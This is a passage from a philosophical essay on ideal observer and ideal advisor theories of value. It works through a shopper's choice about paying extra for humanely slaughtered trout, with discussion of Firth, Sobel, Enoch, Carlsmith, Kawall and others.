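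The exemplar model also fails when a person's reason for acting comes from the defect that idealising removes. Ruth had a reason to read up on fish welfare, but a fully informed Ruth would have no such reason, so if Ruth copied her, she would stay uninformed. This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope named in 1978. Roughly, a philosopher commits it by explaining a fact about a person in terms of what would be true if that person were different, while overlooking that the difference would change the fact being explained. Railton's formula avoids this because A+ has to consider what A should want in A's condition, which includes knowing less than A+ does.

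We have to specify whether an ideal advisor should take a person's ignorance into account. Suppose Ruth is standing outside a holiday cottage and doesn't know the code for the key safe. Her advisor knows that the code is 4172 and may simply want her to dial it. That would get her in, but it doesn't help Ruth, who doesn't know the code and has reason to ring the owner. The advisor will want her to ring the owner only if it treats her ignorance as part of her circumstances, as it treats the squash player's temper.

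It can't always do so, however. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. Williams held that the man has no reason to drink it, and an advisor can get this right only by using information the man lacks. Drinking can still be sensible given what the man knows, because that is a different question from what would in fact be best. Ruth's problem with the trout is also about what is sensible given what she knows, since she has to act before she finds out the verdict.

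The advisor must also know which of a person's desires to take as given. Tubert suggests separating desires that rest on other desires from those that don't. If someone wants to catch the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and thinks the number 5 goes there, her advisor can ignore that desire as mistaken if the bus goes elsewhere. A craving for pickles doesn't rest on any further desire, so no reasoning could show it to be a mistake, and the advisor should count it among the person's circumstances. On Tubert's account, a person has a reason to do something if and only if a version of her that deliberates soundly would advise it, taking as given what she is capable of and the desires that don't rest on other desires.

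The advisor model keeps reasons closely tied to the actual person. Philip Pettit and Smith had argued that it also allows for external reasons, which a person can't recognise and respond to herself. Tubert replies that the squash case rules this out. The advisor doesn't want the player to shake hands because she can't do it peacefully, and by the same principle it will never recommend anything the person it advises is incapable of doing. Others, including Sobel and Robert Johnson, have objected that the model breaks the link between reasons and motivation, which Tubert also denies. If she is right, a man who could never come to care about trout through sound reasoning seems to have no reason of this sort to spare them. A person who wants a standard for criticising her most basic concerns will need an observer rather than an advisor.

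Firth's theory largely avoids the conditional fallacy. He defined right and wrong by how an observer would react to an act, so nobody has to imitate the observer. The observer can approve of Ruth's reading even though it has nothing to look up itself.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

Full information is hard to define. J. David Velleman made this point in 1988 against Richard Brandt, who thought that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman objected that people can represent the same fact in different ways, and that the representation affects what they want. Ruth could read that a farm kills 40,000 trout a week without stunning them, or she could watch a film of it. She would learn the same fact either way, but the film might affect her much more. Having the advisor always choose the more vivid form wouldn't solve the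 problem, since a film of an operation could put somebody off surgery she badly needs.

The advisor has even more trouble comparing whole lives. Sobel argued in 1994 that descriptions can't tell the advisor everything, because a person may need to live a life to appreciate it. But if the advisor lives several lives in turn, each may change how the advisor experiences the next. An orchard might seem peaceful after ten years on a hospital ward and dull after ten years as a touring pianist. Some lives also depend on ignorance of other ways of living. An advisor who remembers living in Paris can't learn what it is like to be a woman who has never left her island and has never wondered what she is missing.

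The advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone who suddenly remembered so many lives would be a reliable judge, or even sane. He also worried that someone with so much experience might see the actual person's life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and want it to end. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes his conclusion that the hope of finding such a fully informed vantage point is "misguided".

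Connie Rosati published a related objection in 1995 (reviewed in Norlin 1995). She argues that some choices between lives are also choices about what sort of person to become. Choosing peach ice cream over liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop. Normally, only someone who already has the right character for one of these lives can fully appreciate it. Rosati concludes that an advisor who could appreciate both would need to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

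Her other objection is that even a coherent advisor might lack authority. A tactless woman's advisor must be able to feel what her friends feel in order to understand how she hurts them. If the woman lacks that empathy, she may see no reason to care what this more sensitive version of herself wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to order a chocolate pie. Don Loeb, also writing in 1995, thought a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the original person that it is hard to see how its wishes could bear on her good. The trout's advisor is an extreme case of the same problem.

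Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He treats whether people would care about their advisors' wishes as an empirical question. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati's separate argument that full information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motivations. The tactless woman might wish that she were kinder, and then her advisor's sensitivity would be something she already aspires to. This answers Rosati for people who have the relevant ideal, but a woman who is content to be tactless can still disregard her advisor's wishes.

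A more general reply is to ask for less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't affect a theory on which the person knows everything she is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Fumagalli similarly rejects theories that appeal to the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends theories that require accurate information and considered judgement, and adds that how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. This seems right for Lonnie, who needs to know about dehydration but doesn't need to have lived as a pianist. But sometimes one more fact would reverse a person's preference, and then what is good for her depends on when we stop telling her things. The natural place to stop is where further information would make no difference, but to identify that point we would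 have to know what a fully informed person would want.

One could handle the effects of order with a method from food tasting. Sobel notes that a careful test of ice cream might vary the order of the flavours and cleanse the taster's palate between them. If she prefers peach whatever she tasted before it, the order isn't responsible. Similarly, if a person's advisor would favour the same life in whichever order it learned about the alternatives, the order's effects on the advisor wouldn't matter. The method fails when different orders produce different verdicts, because an advisor that has lived another life can't be restored to the person it was before.

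Firth's theory needs some of these replies too, because his observer has to imagine everybody's experience vividly, which is at least as demanding as comparing one person's possible lives. Ruth's question about £2 is much smaller, and estimating the observer's verdict on it doesn't obviously require comparing whole lives.

### When advisors disagree

If the order of learning matters, Ruth has several possible advisors rather than one, and they could vote. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings of options into a single choice, and its mathematics doesn't require the voters to be different people.

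Suppose Ruth can stay in her job as a school librarian, retrain as a nurse or take over her aunt's orchard. Three of her advisors have lived all three lives, each in a different order, and each ranks its most recent life highest and its earliest lowest.

| Advisor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Library | Nursing | Orchard |
| B | Nursing | Orchard | Library |
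| C | Orchard | Library | Nursing |

A and C prefer the library to nursing, so the library wins that vote two to one. Nursing beats the orchard by the same margin, with votes from A and B, and the orchard beats the library with votes from B and C. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each advisor's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Ruth could hold two votes and eliminate the loser of the first. If she starts with the library against nursing, the library wins and then loses to the orchard. If she starts with nursing against the orchard, nursing wins and then loses to the library. Whichever option she leaves out of the first vote will win the second, so her career depends on the order of the votes. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because each option gets three points.

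Adding more advisors may not settle the matter. Three lives can be lived in six orders, and if all six advisors vote according to the same pattern, every pair of options ties three to three. A tie is the right result here because these advisors' preferences reflect only which life came last. If five of the six had chosen nursing despite the order, Ruth would have had some evidence in its favor.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent overall ranking. The rule should put one option above another if every voter does, and its ranking of any two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet these conditions make one voter a dictator, whose preference between any two options always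 prevails.

The advisors could escape the cycle by reporting how strongly they prefer each option. Suppose A gives the library 9 out of 10, nursing 8 and the orchard 2. B gives nursing 9, the orchard 5 and the library 4, and C gives the orchard 7, the library 6 and nursing 5. Their rankings are the same as before, but nursing now wins with 22 points to the library's 19 and the orchard's 14. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same to all three advisors. That may be a fair assumption for versions of one person who differ slightly, but it becomes less fair the more their different lives have changed them.

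Ruth could also follow her advisors only where they are unanimous. They don't agree on the ranking of any two of these careers, so on this approach none of the three is better for her than another. But if they all thought each of the three would be better for her than her cousin's plan to sell timeshares, she would have a reason to turn her cousin down. This approach is similar to Carson's view of ideal observers and has the same advantage of keeping whatever agreement there is.

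Ruth's advisor and a fish farmer's advisor could learn the same facts about trout in the same order and still want different things, because the people they advise care about different things. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this failure to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which define value by what "we" would be disposed to value. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for the goals of a very powerful AI, extends the ideal advisor to many people. The AI would act on the wishes that people's idealised selves would agree on. Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide whose advisors to include before combining their wishes, and Ruth's trout, which has no advisor, would count only as much as the included advisors wanted it to.

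## Whether an idealised judge reveals value or creates it

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about the ideal observer. Suppose Ruth learned that the observer would think it worth £2 to prevent the trout's pain. The observer might think this because the pain is worth preventing anyway, and a judge who knows everything about trout is well placed to notice. Or the pain might be worth preventing only because the observer thinks so.

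Someone who thinks the observer reveals value and someone who thinks it creates value can both accept that a thing is bad if and only if the observer would disapprove of it, and so agree about every case. They disagree about whether its badness explains the disapproval or the other way round. Sobel draws this distinction, for theories of a person's own good, between desires that ground what is good for her and desires that merely track it. Agreement among observers wouldn't settle the matter. If every ideal observer minded the trout's pain, a moral realist could say that they had all noticed the same fact, and a defender of response-dependence could say that their shared reaction made the pain bad.

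### What Ruth's guess is about

Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that the observer would think it worth £2 to prevent the pain. If the observer's reaction creates value, this is also her credence that preventing the pain is worth £2. Her guess is a prediction about a mind that doesn't exist. She may be wrong about what trout feel or how such a mind would react, and she may have picked the wrong sort of observer. But once she has settled on an observer, she can't also wonder whether its verdict is true.

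If the observer only reveals value, she can wonder exactly that. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, which doesn't guarantee that it gets the moral ones right. Suppose Ruth thinks that if the observer judged the pain worth £2, there would be a 90% chance that it was, and that if the observer judged otherwise, there would still be a 10% chance. Her credence that preventing the pain is worth £2 is then:

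0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

She treats the observer's verdict as evidence about value, just as a doctor uses a blood test as evidence about a patient's health. If she thought the observer could not detect value, the 90% and 10% probabilities would be equal, and she would learn nothing about value by guessing its verdict.

Both answers face problems. If the observer creates value, then what is valuable depends on a judge's psychology, which was Lewis's worry about seasickness. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) describes a problem for realists that he takes from Christine Korsgaard. Realists such as Derek Parfit think that truths about reasons are necessary, like those of mathematics. But reasons have weights that determine what particular people should do in particular situations. Jurjako finds it puzzling that necessary truths should already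 fit the problems of creatures who might have turned out differently.

One of his critics, Yifan Sun, gives the example of a son who has a reason to ring his mother when she is expecting a call, but not when she is napping. Sun thinks a realist can easily explain this, because although the circumstances vary, it is a necessary truth that anyone in those circumstances has that reason. Jurjako replies that the son has the reason because he cares about his mother, and that if she had always treated him badly, he might have a reason not to ring, or even a reason to ring during her nap. The realist can consistently add caring to the list of circumstances, but that still doesn't explain why these are the necessary truths.

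### Enoch's challenge

People who think a judge's responses create value usually require the judge to be well informed, calm or impartial. David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks how they can justify these requirements.

His example is a watch. If you want your watch to tell the time reliably, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a neglected watch may get it wrong. If the time did depend on the watch, so that it was four o'clock because your watch read four, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. The watch might stop at four, but it would then stay four o'clock. You might still have some reason to look after the watch, but not to make sure it told the right time.

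The argument, which Sobel sets out in detail before replying to it, goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who says that value depends on the responses of an improved judge, instead of those of actual people, owes a reason for the improvement.
2. The natural reason for improving a judge is that it will then be better at detecting a truth that doesn't depend on its responses.
3. If the judge's responses create value, there is no such truth about value for it to detect.
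4. No other reason for the improvement fits the concerns that lead people to think that responses create value.
5. So people who think that responses create value have no good reason to appeal to an improved judge.

We want to call an observer's reaction mistaken if it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that the farm stuns its trout. But if the observer's reactions create value, we need to explain why a false belief should disqualify a reaction.

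Most of the dispute is over premise 4. Enoch supports it by examining other possible reasons for idealising. One is that idealising produces more plausible results, since a theory based on actual desires seems to imply that petrol is good for the man who mistakes it for gin. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs more in its favour than correct answers, because one could construct many theories to fit them. Lewis suggested another reason, which is that we already trust our desires more when we have fully imagined what we want. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us detect them.

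Enoch also argues that the usual motives for response-dependence favour actual responses over idealised ones. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that would engage her, and Williams wanted a person's reasons to be capable of explaining what she does. Enoch thinks both concerns are about people as they actually are. He thinks nobody would have idealised if actual desires had given acceptable results, so the idealised judge was introduced to fix a failing theory.

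Enoch exempts from his argument anyone who openly sets out to revise our idea of value. Such a person can say that ordinary moral thought assumes independent facts, that there aren't any, and that an ideal judge's reactions are the best available replacement. Campbell's benevolent observer is a proposal of this kind. Sobel points out that many prominent idealisers, including Brandt and Lewis, offered their theories in the same spirit, so Enoch's argument may apply to fewer philosophers than it first seems to.

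### Reasons to idealise without an independent truth

One response is to accept Enoch's conclusion and do without the improved judge. Regan Reitsma, another critic whom Jurjako answers, thinks actual desires can handle the petrol case. The drinker wants gin, and drinking petrol won't get him gin, so his actual desire gives him no reason to drink what is in the glass. Reitsma adds that improving the drinker might do damage. If the drinker reflected at length on dishonest waiters, he might never want to drink in a bar again, and it seems odd to let that decide what he has reason to do now. Jurjako replies that an ideal advisor would advise the drinker as he is, without making him go through this reflection. He also thinks Reitsma still relies on idealisation, because asking what is advisable for the drinker means asking what someone better informed would advise. Actual desires don't help Ruth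 much, because she wants both to save £2 and to treat trout decently, and she was hoping the observer would settle that conflict.

Sobel, Kauppinen and Jurjako all keep the improved judge and deny premise 4, but they give different reasons for the improvement.

Sobel's reason is that a desire formed in ignorance is not, in one sense, a desire for what the person will get. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines. If her desires determine what is good for her, we need to know whether she wants the marriage she would actually have, and for that she needs an accurate idea of it, or what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast". The improved judge therefore does have an independent truth to track, but it is a truth about what the option would be like, not about how valuable it is. The organisers of Sobel's ice-cream tasting, for example, can do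 their job without a view about which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. A visitor who asks a local where to eat isn't submitting to an alien standard, and it would be strange for her to refuse to ask in case the answer gave her desires that weren't really hers. Williams held only that reasons must be capable of motivating a person, because he wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to respond to their reasons. Sobel also doubts that idealisers were trying to rig the results. A common complaint about full information theories is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, so someone who had already decided on the answers would be unlikely to choose this way of reaching them.

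Enoch was unconvinced and renews the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He starts from the fact that response-dependence theorists rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. Sobel has a good explanation for privileging informed responses, but Firth's observer needs more than information. Learning about trout makes Ruth's desire more truly a desire about trout, whereas disregarding her own £2 doesn't. Sobel's reason therefore supports the observer's omniscience and perhaps its vivid imagination, but not its disinterest or its calm. It defends an advisor better than an observer, and Sobel claims no more than that, since he confines his reply to theories of well-being.

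Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, also finds Sobel's reply too narrow, and argues that the reason to idealise comes from the trouble that uncorrected reactions cause. People who act on every desire may end up with poor health, a broken marriage or garish wallpaper, which they themselves want to avoid. So they learn to discount some of their reactions and to defer to people who react more sensibly. Kauppinen counts a point of view as ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid such trouble. People can have an excellent reason to agree on a point of view without believing that it is the true one, just as drivers can when they agree on a side of the road.

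Different problems need different judges. Quarrels need something like Smith's impartial spectator, boredom needs an experienced and unprejudiced critic, and a person who keeps failing to get what she wants needs an ideal advisor. This explains why someone can be admirable by one standard and not by another, like Kauppinen's imagined entertainer Lady Giga, who dresses brilliantly and is mean to her assistants. It also explains why philosophers have proposed both ideal observers and ideal advisors.

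Kauppinen's reply is the most convincing on impartiality, but it is awkward for Ruth. He thinks the function of moral judgement is to prevent conflict between agents with competing goals, so that more of their desires are satisfied. If Ruth cheats the fishmonger, he will complain, but a trout can't. A spectator who was impartial between shoppers, fishmongers and farmers might therefore prevent conflict while ignoring fish. Kauppinen's spectator is also sympathetic and might sympathise with the trout, but the need to prevent conflict wouldn't explain why it should.

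Jurjako defends a theory on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed, when rational, to do it on the basis of that fact. He thinks a theory needs such a condition to distinguish what is a reason from what only seems to be one. If whatever moved her counted as a reason, she could never be wrong about her reasons. The comparison with colour suggests that this distinction doesn't require an independent truth. Even if a tomato is red only because it looks red to normal observers in daylight, it is still red under a green lamp, where it doesn't look red. So we have good reason to specify the light even if colour doesn't exist apart from perceivers.

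Adopting a theory like this may mean revising what people ordinarily believe about reasons, which Enoch's exception allows. Attila Tanyi objects that reasons might lose their authority if they depend on our responses, whereas nothing of great importance changes if colours depend on our eyes. Jurjako answers that his theory still relies on a standard of rationality, which people can fail to meet. He also thinks that revision may be unnecessary, and cites studies in which ordinary people don't clearly treat morality as objective. Tanyi doubts that unreflective answers show much, and Sun thinks the studies are neutral. Jurjako replies that newer studies elicit more considered judgements, and that neutral results would be enough for him, because he only needs to deny that ordinary thought presupposes independent facts.

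Parfit used the value of information to argue against response-dependence. When we make important decisions, we ought to learn more about the possible outcomes, and he thought this made sense only if the outcomes might have features that give us reasons to want or avoid them, whatever our desires. Jurjako replies that these features may give us reasons because of how we would respond to them. Ruth can read about trout to discover something she would care about, without assuming that it would matter even if nobody were capable of caring. Jurjako's reply seems right, so we can't infer from the value of research whether the observer reveals value or creates it.

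Jurjako's main argument shows that a response-dependent theory needs some condition under which reactions count, but many different conditions would allow people to be wrong about value. If value depended on how Ruth would react after three glasses of wine, she could be wrong about it when sober. We still need a reason to count her rational reactions rather than her drunk ones.

### Which idealisation to choose

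The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has used this question to challenge a version of the ideal advisor theory that he had treated as something like his own best guess. In this version, the advisor creates value, so a thing is valuable relative to a person because an idealised version of her would value it.

The choice of idealisation would be easy if people were like Clippy, an imaginary robot with a built-in instruction to maximise paperclips. We could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check that the instruction was still there. But we wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it valued, because we could just read the instruction. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such instruction, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, which idealisation is meant to turn into definite values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the process produces, so we can't insist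 that it leave them unchanged.

Carlsmith imagines what he would value if he had full information. No human brain could hold it all, so he supposes that his idealised self, galaxy Joe, has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe explains that it is a bit like happiness, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an enormous mistake.

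A realist can say that galaxy Joe either has or hasn't discovered something valuable, even if Carlsmith can't tell which. If idealised reactions create value, there is no such discovery to make. The machines are then valuable relative to Carlsmith if galaxy Joe is the right idealisation of him. Galaxy Joe's enthusiasm for the machines doesn't show that he is, because he might equally be an alien who began as Joe.

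The same problem arises with ordinary persuasion. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns it would have this effect on her. She might regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. If there is an independent truth about egoism, the book would lead her either towards it or away from it. If there isn't, we need some other way to distinguish insight from brainwashing.

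Carlsmith considers a test for suspicious persuasion, which asks whether it would have worked whatever the message was. An orator who can convince people of anything is a dubious guide to value. However, most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and we don't usually think of that attachment as brainwashing. The test also misses some suspicious cases. For example, the novel would pass if it converted people only because of what it says about egoism.

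Carlsmith considers three ways of determining the right idealisation procedure. One is to specify it without consulting anybody's attitudes, and the obvious candidate is full information. This has some appeal, because a person with all the facts has nothing more to learn from the world. Full information also corrects mistakes about means. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants to make his puppy happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness.

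But facts don't settle conflicts between things a person values for their own sake. Another of his characters, Giovanni, thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he could know everything about both children without learning which. Requiring the judge to be calm, empathetic or fond of simple principles is a value judgement that needs its own defence, as does Firth's list of traits. Physicists may have evidence that simple theories tend to be true, but here there is no independent truth to test simplicity against. The order in which a judge learns the facts may matter too, as it did for Ruth's advisors. And it isn't obvious that a galaxy-sized mind has any authority over the creature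 it started from, since few people would want a vastly more intelligent version of their dog to decide whether the vet should put the dog down.

We might instead let the person choose the procedure. If she trusts her calm judgement more than her angry judgement, her calm self becomes the judge, and the standard is at least her own. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as about everything else. It is also unclear why her preferences about procedure should overrule her others. If she wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, she has two desires, and we need a reason to side with the second. This approach also makes her infallible about procedure. Someone could endorse a way of thinking that shuts out new evidence early and leaves him permanently deceived, and we would like to say that he wouldn't have endorsed it if he had thought more carefully.

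Carlsmith's remaining option is to let a person's idealised attitudes determine which idealisation to use, but this is circular. We can't consult his idealised self until we know how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. We could require only that a procedure endorse itself, meaning that anyone who went through it would approve of having done so. But that is far too easy to satisfy, because skilled brainwashing can also leave its victims grateful. Adding more checks doesn't end the problem either. If ten copies of a person would think about each step for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think about it for a million and might find a mistake that the ten had missed.

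Carlsmith also thinks these problems show that a person can't rely on an idealised self to supply all her values, but he still thinks idealised selves can be useful. Different procedures might converge on similar values, or at least agree about a lot. He doubts that any remotely plausible idealised version of himself would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so doing it would be a mistake, however much those selves disagree about other things. Carson said something similar about disagreement among ideal observers, and the position is sensible here too. Ruth's credence of 0.2 in a split verdict therefore also has to cover the possibility that reasonable ways of choosing an observer give different answers about the trout.

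Realists can say that one procedure is better than another because it leads more reliably to the truth about value. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because they still have to find out which procedure is more reliable. Nobody has an independent list of what is valuable to check the observer against, in the way we can check a watch against other clocks.

### Guessing without settling the question

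Ruth doesn't have to answer the Euthyphro question before she buys a fish. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each answer. Her credence that preventing the pain is worth £2 was 0.58 if the observer reveals value and 0.6 if it creates value, so her overall credence is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.59. The question makes little difference to her because she thinks the observer would be good at detecting value. It would make more difference if she doubted this, for instance because she thought normal human reactions had evolved for reasons other than finding moral truths.

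Whichever answer is correct, Ruth has a reason to care how an informed and impartial judge would react. If the observer reveals value, its reaction is evidence, like a good witness's testimony, and its information and impartiality matter because they remove sources of error. If the observer creates value, its reaction settles the matter, and Ruth needs evidence about what that reaction would be. She can't consult the observer, but her own response is some evidence, provided that she has read about the fish and tried to put the £2 out of her mind. It is weaker evidence than the observer's response would be.

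Whether an ideal observer reveals value or creates it matters if its verdict turns out to be appalling. Suppose someone became convinced that any ideal observer, knowing everything about trout, would be delighted to watch them suffocate. If the observer only reveals value, she could conclude that it was unreliable. If it creates value, she would have to accept that the suffocation was good, or argue that she had chosen the wrong observer.

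## How a limited person can estimate the observer's verdict

Ruth has been using a credence of 0.6 that the observer would think it worth £2 to prevent the trout's pain, but so far she has given no reason for that number. Some philosophers doubt that anybody could give a good reason for such a number. Sayre-McCord (1994) states this doubt most fully in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, which explains why Hume would not have wanted an ideal observer as his standard.

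The doubt is that people can't take up the observer's standpoint, because they lack its knowledge and powers of mind. They also can't predict its reactions from outside, because those reactions would depend on remote facts, such as all the subtle, long-term effects of someone's character on other people. If so, the observer gives people no practical standard for settling their disputes.

Linda Zagzebski shares the first two worries. She allows that anyone might become impartial through effort, but finds it much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how one would then react. Margaret Urban Walker and Marilyn Friedman think that talk of ideal judges distracts from how people actually come to understand one another. Walker wants philosophers to study how close friends, parents and counsellors learn what it is like to be someone else. Friedman recommends conversation, because other people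 can often see prejudices that we miss in ourselves.

Kawall answers all four in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. He first points out that every moral theory is hard to apply. Utilitarians can't foresee all the effects of an act, and Kantians struggle to say which principles could serve as universal laws. This is true, but Ruth's position is a little worse than the utilitarian's. An unsure utilitarian mainly lacks facts, whereas Ruth also has to predict how a mind that doesn't exist would react to them.

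### Predicting a mind without sharing it

Kawall notes that we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate, if we have a good method for working out what bats do. In the same way, Ruth can predict the observer's reactions without having its standpoint. Kawall thinks that someone who knows the main facts of a case and has a decent character will usually react much as the observer would. For example, we can be confident that the observer would object to torture, and we can explain why by pointing to the suffering it causes.

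However, we can't check predictions about an ideal observer as we can check predictions about bats. If a zoologist predicts that a bat will turn left and it turns right, she can revise her method. We have never watched an ideal observer, only other people, some of them better informed and less biased than others, so any prediction about the observer extrapolates from them. We don't have to extrapolate far to predict the observer's view of torture, which most informed people already condemn, but we have to extrapolate further to predict its view of how we should treat trout.

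Walker and Friedman seem to assume that ideal observer theorists want people to imagine being the observer whenever they face a moral question. Cynthia Stark points out that Firth never recommends this. His theory gives a standard for whether moral judgements are correct and leaves open how people should reach them. Courts rely on the same distinction. A guilty verdict is correct if the defendant committed the crime, but jurors, who did not see it happen, reach their verdict by listening to witnesses.

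Ruth can therefore use whatever procedure works, including the ones Walker and Friedman recommend. She might talk to a vet, or to a friend who thinks she is sentimental about animals. Sometimes the best procedure is not to deliberate at all. Kawall describes a father who runs into a burning house to save his child without wondering what an ideal observer would think, and suggests that the observer might approve of him more for that. This seems to fully answer the charge that the theory recommends a bad way of thinking. But Ruth still needs some reason to believe that her procedure leads to the observer's verdict.

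Kawall argues that a limited person could know the observer's verdict without being sure of it, since most epistemologists no longer think knowledge requires certainty. Nor does knowledge require knowing that one knows, because that requirement would repeat without end. He relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer can't prove that it does. For example, most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to explain how.

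Reliabilism implies that if people's careful moral reactions usually match the observer's, then people often know its verdicts. The reply assumes that they usually match, which the critics doubt. Kawall has shown that knowledge of the observer's verdicts is possible, and that the critics can't rule it out merely by demanding certainty. But Ruth wants to know how much weight to put on her own reaction, and knowing that she can trust it if it is reliable doesn't help her decide.

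### Dorothy Day and the weather on distant planets

For some evidence of reliability, Kawall points to people who are unusually good and well informed. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement, knew a great deal about the lives of poor and unemployed people. In 1933 she set up a house in New York to help people made homeless in the Great Depression, and dozens more houses followed. Kawall argues that if someone with her knowledge and character thought this work important, a virtuous observer probably would too. We can learn from such people's commitments, ask them for advice if they are alive, and gradually come to react more as they do.

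The difficulty is choosing the exemplars. Many people admire Day because they already think it good to help the poor. Someone who thought charity made people idle would choose a different exemplar and reach a different conclusion about what the observer values. We learn more from an exemplar we admire for something unrelated to the question. Suppose Ruth admires a colleague for her honesty and good sense, then learns that the colleague has read about fish farming and won't buy fish killed without stunning. Ruth didn't choose the colleague for her views on fish, so those views are some evidence of what the observer would value.

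Exemplars also help with the worry that an observer's reactions might depend on remote facts, which would make them impossible for humans to predict. An observer's reaction to a white lie might conceivably depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall compares this to the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving us about everything. We can't refute either hypothesis, but we have no reason to believe them, and there is no sign that Day considered facts like the motion of comets when she decided whom to help.

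Other inaccessible facts clearly would matter, such as the real motives of a very good liar. Kawall accepts that people will sometimes misjudge such cases because of human limitations. He adds that an observer can judge both whether an act was right, given all the facts, and whether it was justified, given what the person could reasonably have known. If Ruth buys a trout with a forged "stunned" label, her purchase may be justified but not right. Kawall gives an example of the reverse, in which a lunatic tries to poison a village by putting fluoride in its water supply, but happens to add the ideal dose and strengthens everyone's teeth.

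Sayre-McCord's last worry was about settling disputes, and he prefers Hume's general point of view for that purpose. Kawall doubts that this standpoint is much easier to reach than the observer's. It requires knowing a person's real character, which may be hidden, and deciding whose welfare to consider, which for a politician may include a whole nation's. Two people can also disagree about which of them has reached it.

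In a note, Sayre-McCord concedes that it might be enough for everyone to make their best estimate of the observer's response. He still sides with Hume, because people who see an act's effects differently will probably estimate the observer's response differently too. That is a serious objection if the standard is meant to get a town to agree. But Ruth only wants an estimate she can act on, and she can use other people's disagreement to help make it.

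### Evidence about an absent judge

One source of evidence is the direction in which people's verdicts change as they learn more. *Ignorance and Moral Judgment* reports two experiments that varied what people knew about the relevant consequences, and found broad support for the idea that moral judgements depend on such knowledge. Suppose researchers ask shoppers whether they would pay £2 more for a trout that was stunned before slaughter, and 35% of those who know nothing about how trout die say yes, compared with 50% of those who have read a page about it and 60% of those who have read a whole report. If the researchers decided at random who read what, this is some evidence that a fully informed judge would say yes too. If the shoppers chose for themselves, the evidence is much weaker, because people who read reports about fish probably cared about fish already.

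Even a well-designed study gives people only a small part of what an omniscient observer would know. The next fact might reverse the trend, for instance if shoppers learned that the stunning equipment often fails. Ruth should therefore give more weight to a trend that has persisted through several very different kinds of information than to one that rests on a single vivid fact.

She can also correct for her biases, though only for those she recognises. The £2 is hers, so she can ask what she would think if a stranger were paying it. If she would then want the stranger to buy the stunned trout, her reluctance probably has more to do with having to pay than with the fish. But she may also be biased towards buying it, because she likes to think of herself as kind or wants the fishmonger to think so. Correcting only for the £2 would then make her estimate worse.

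Ruth can also check whether her verdicts are consistent. Suppose she already pays £2 extra for chicken from a farm that stuns its birds properly, and she can't find a relevant difference between the bird's pain and the trout's. An ideal observer wouldn't treat the two cases differently without one, so at least one of her verdicts must differ from the observer's. She may have been too generous to the chicken or too mean to the trout, and consistency alone can't show which. *The artificial moral advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI system modelled on Firth's observer that would be disinterested and consistent but take account of the user's own principles.

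### Two judges who agree

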